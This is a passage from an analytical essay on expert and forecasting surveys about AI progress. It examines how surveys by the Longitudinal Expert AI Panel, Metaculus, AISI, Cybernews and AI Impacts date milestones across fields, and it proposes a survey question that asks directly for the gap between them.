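The panel has also answered questions about single domains. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in the 2025 round gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter at 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The most optimistic quarter also expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50 per cent of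 sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10 per cent.

These answers don't yield a spread, because a probability of solving a mathematical problem can't be compared directly with a share of drug sales. They would be more useful if the institute published each respondent's answers together. If the same people are optimistic about both mathematics and drugs, respondents might all expect a narrow spread and disagree only about when it begins. If different people are optimistic about each, many of them must expect AI to be far ahead in one field and far behind in the other.

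Another of the panel's questions offers scenarios that barely allow for uneven progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a forum post, quotes the scenario for rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. None of the scenarios would fit someone who expected AI to surpass every programmer by 2030 but to write mediocre novels.

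### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI system. A weakly general system has to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American school exam, learn an old video game, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. The first general system has to pass a longer Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and, with suitable robotic equipment, assemble a complicated model car.

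The model car requirement makes the time between the two forecast dates depend partly on robotics, which is outside the claim. Even without that requirement, the interval wouldn't measure how far apart in time AI will match top experts in different professions, because neither question requires AI to match them across a range of professions.

### What stands in the way

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what prevents current systems from automating most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six limitations. Four are the familiar problems with hard-to-check work, long tasks, reliability and learning on the job. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without models that keep learning after release. The fifth is that AI struggles in messy surroundings. For example, Claude failed to make a profit when Anthropic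 put it in charge of a vending machine. The sixth is a lack of original scientific ideas, which most of the experts considered a major weakness. None of the six is mainly about vision or hearing, which fits the earlier evidence that perception is only one weakness among several.

AISI gives no dates for overcoming these limitations, and some of its evidence is old. It extrapolates METR's time horizons with a doubling time of seven months and projects that AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks by 2030. If the time horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach that point considerably earlier.

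The choice of experts also affects the list. AISI mostly interviewed people who think larger versions of today's language models will be enough for AGI. But when the news website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Responses to the Cybernews survey also differed greatly depending on the level of human ability AI was compared with. The survey defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent of respondents said it already existed. Only 5.9 per cent said that AI far exceeding the best experts already existed.

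### How far to trust the respondents

Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers expected machines to do every task moved 19 years earlier, and it moved earlier in every new survey. Unbiased forecasts should move later about as often as earlier, so this is evidence that respondents underestimated the pace of progress. It doesn't show whether they also misjudged how far apart the dates for different fields will be, because they could have underestimated progress equally in every field.

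The latest AI Impacts survey also has problems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they predate most of the results on occupational tasks.

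### A question about the spread

These surveys provide dates for separate milestones, from which a reader has to work out the spread by subtraction. The difference between two median dates can be far from the median gap, as the three invented futures in the discussion of forecasting models showed. A survey could ask for the gap itself:

A survey could ask when AI will match the top experts in ten fields of remote work: software engineering, mathematics, natural science, medical diagnosis, law, finance, management, teaching, negotiation and fiction writing. AI would match them in a field when well-informed clients would rate its work on projects of up to three months as highly as that of the best 1 per cent of professionals. It would also have to work at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. Respondents would assume that someone gives the AI an accurate written description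 of any images or sounds, and that research continues without major disruption. They would judge what is technically possible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They would first name the field in which AI will match the top experts soonest and the year, which could be in the past. They would then estimate how many years after that AI will have matched them in nine of the ten fields, and in all ten. For each, they would give the number of years by which they think there is a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, or answer "never". Finally, they would say which field will be last and what will hold AI back there.

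Asking about nine fields as well as ten would show whether respondents expect a broad spread or a single field that lags behind the rest. The written descriptions remove most of the perceptual difficulty without excluding whole professions such as medicine.

Researchers could give this version to a random half of the respondents and ask the other half to date each of the ten fields separately. They could then calculate a gap from each person's dates and compare the two halves. If the typical gap was three years in one half and thirty in the other, the answers would be better evidence about the effect of the wording than about AI.
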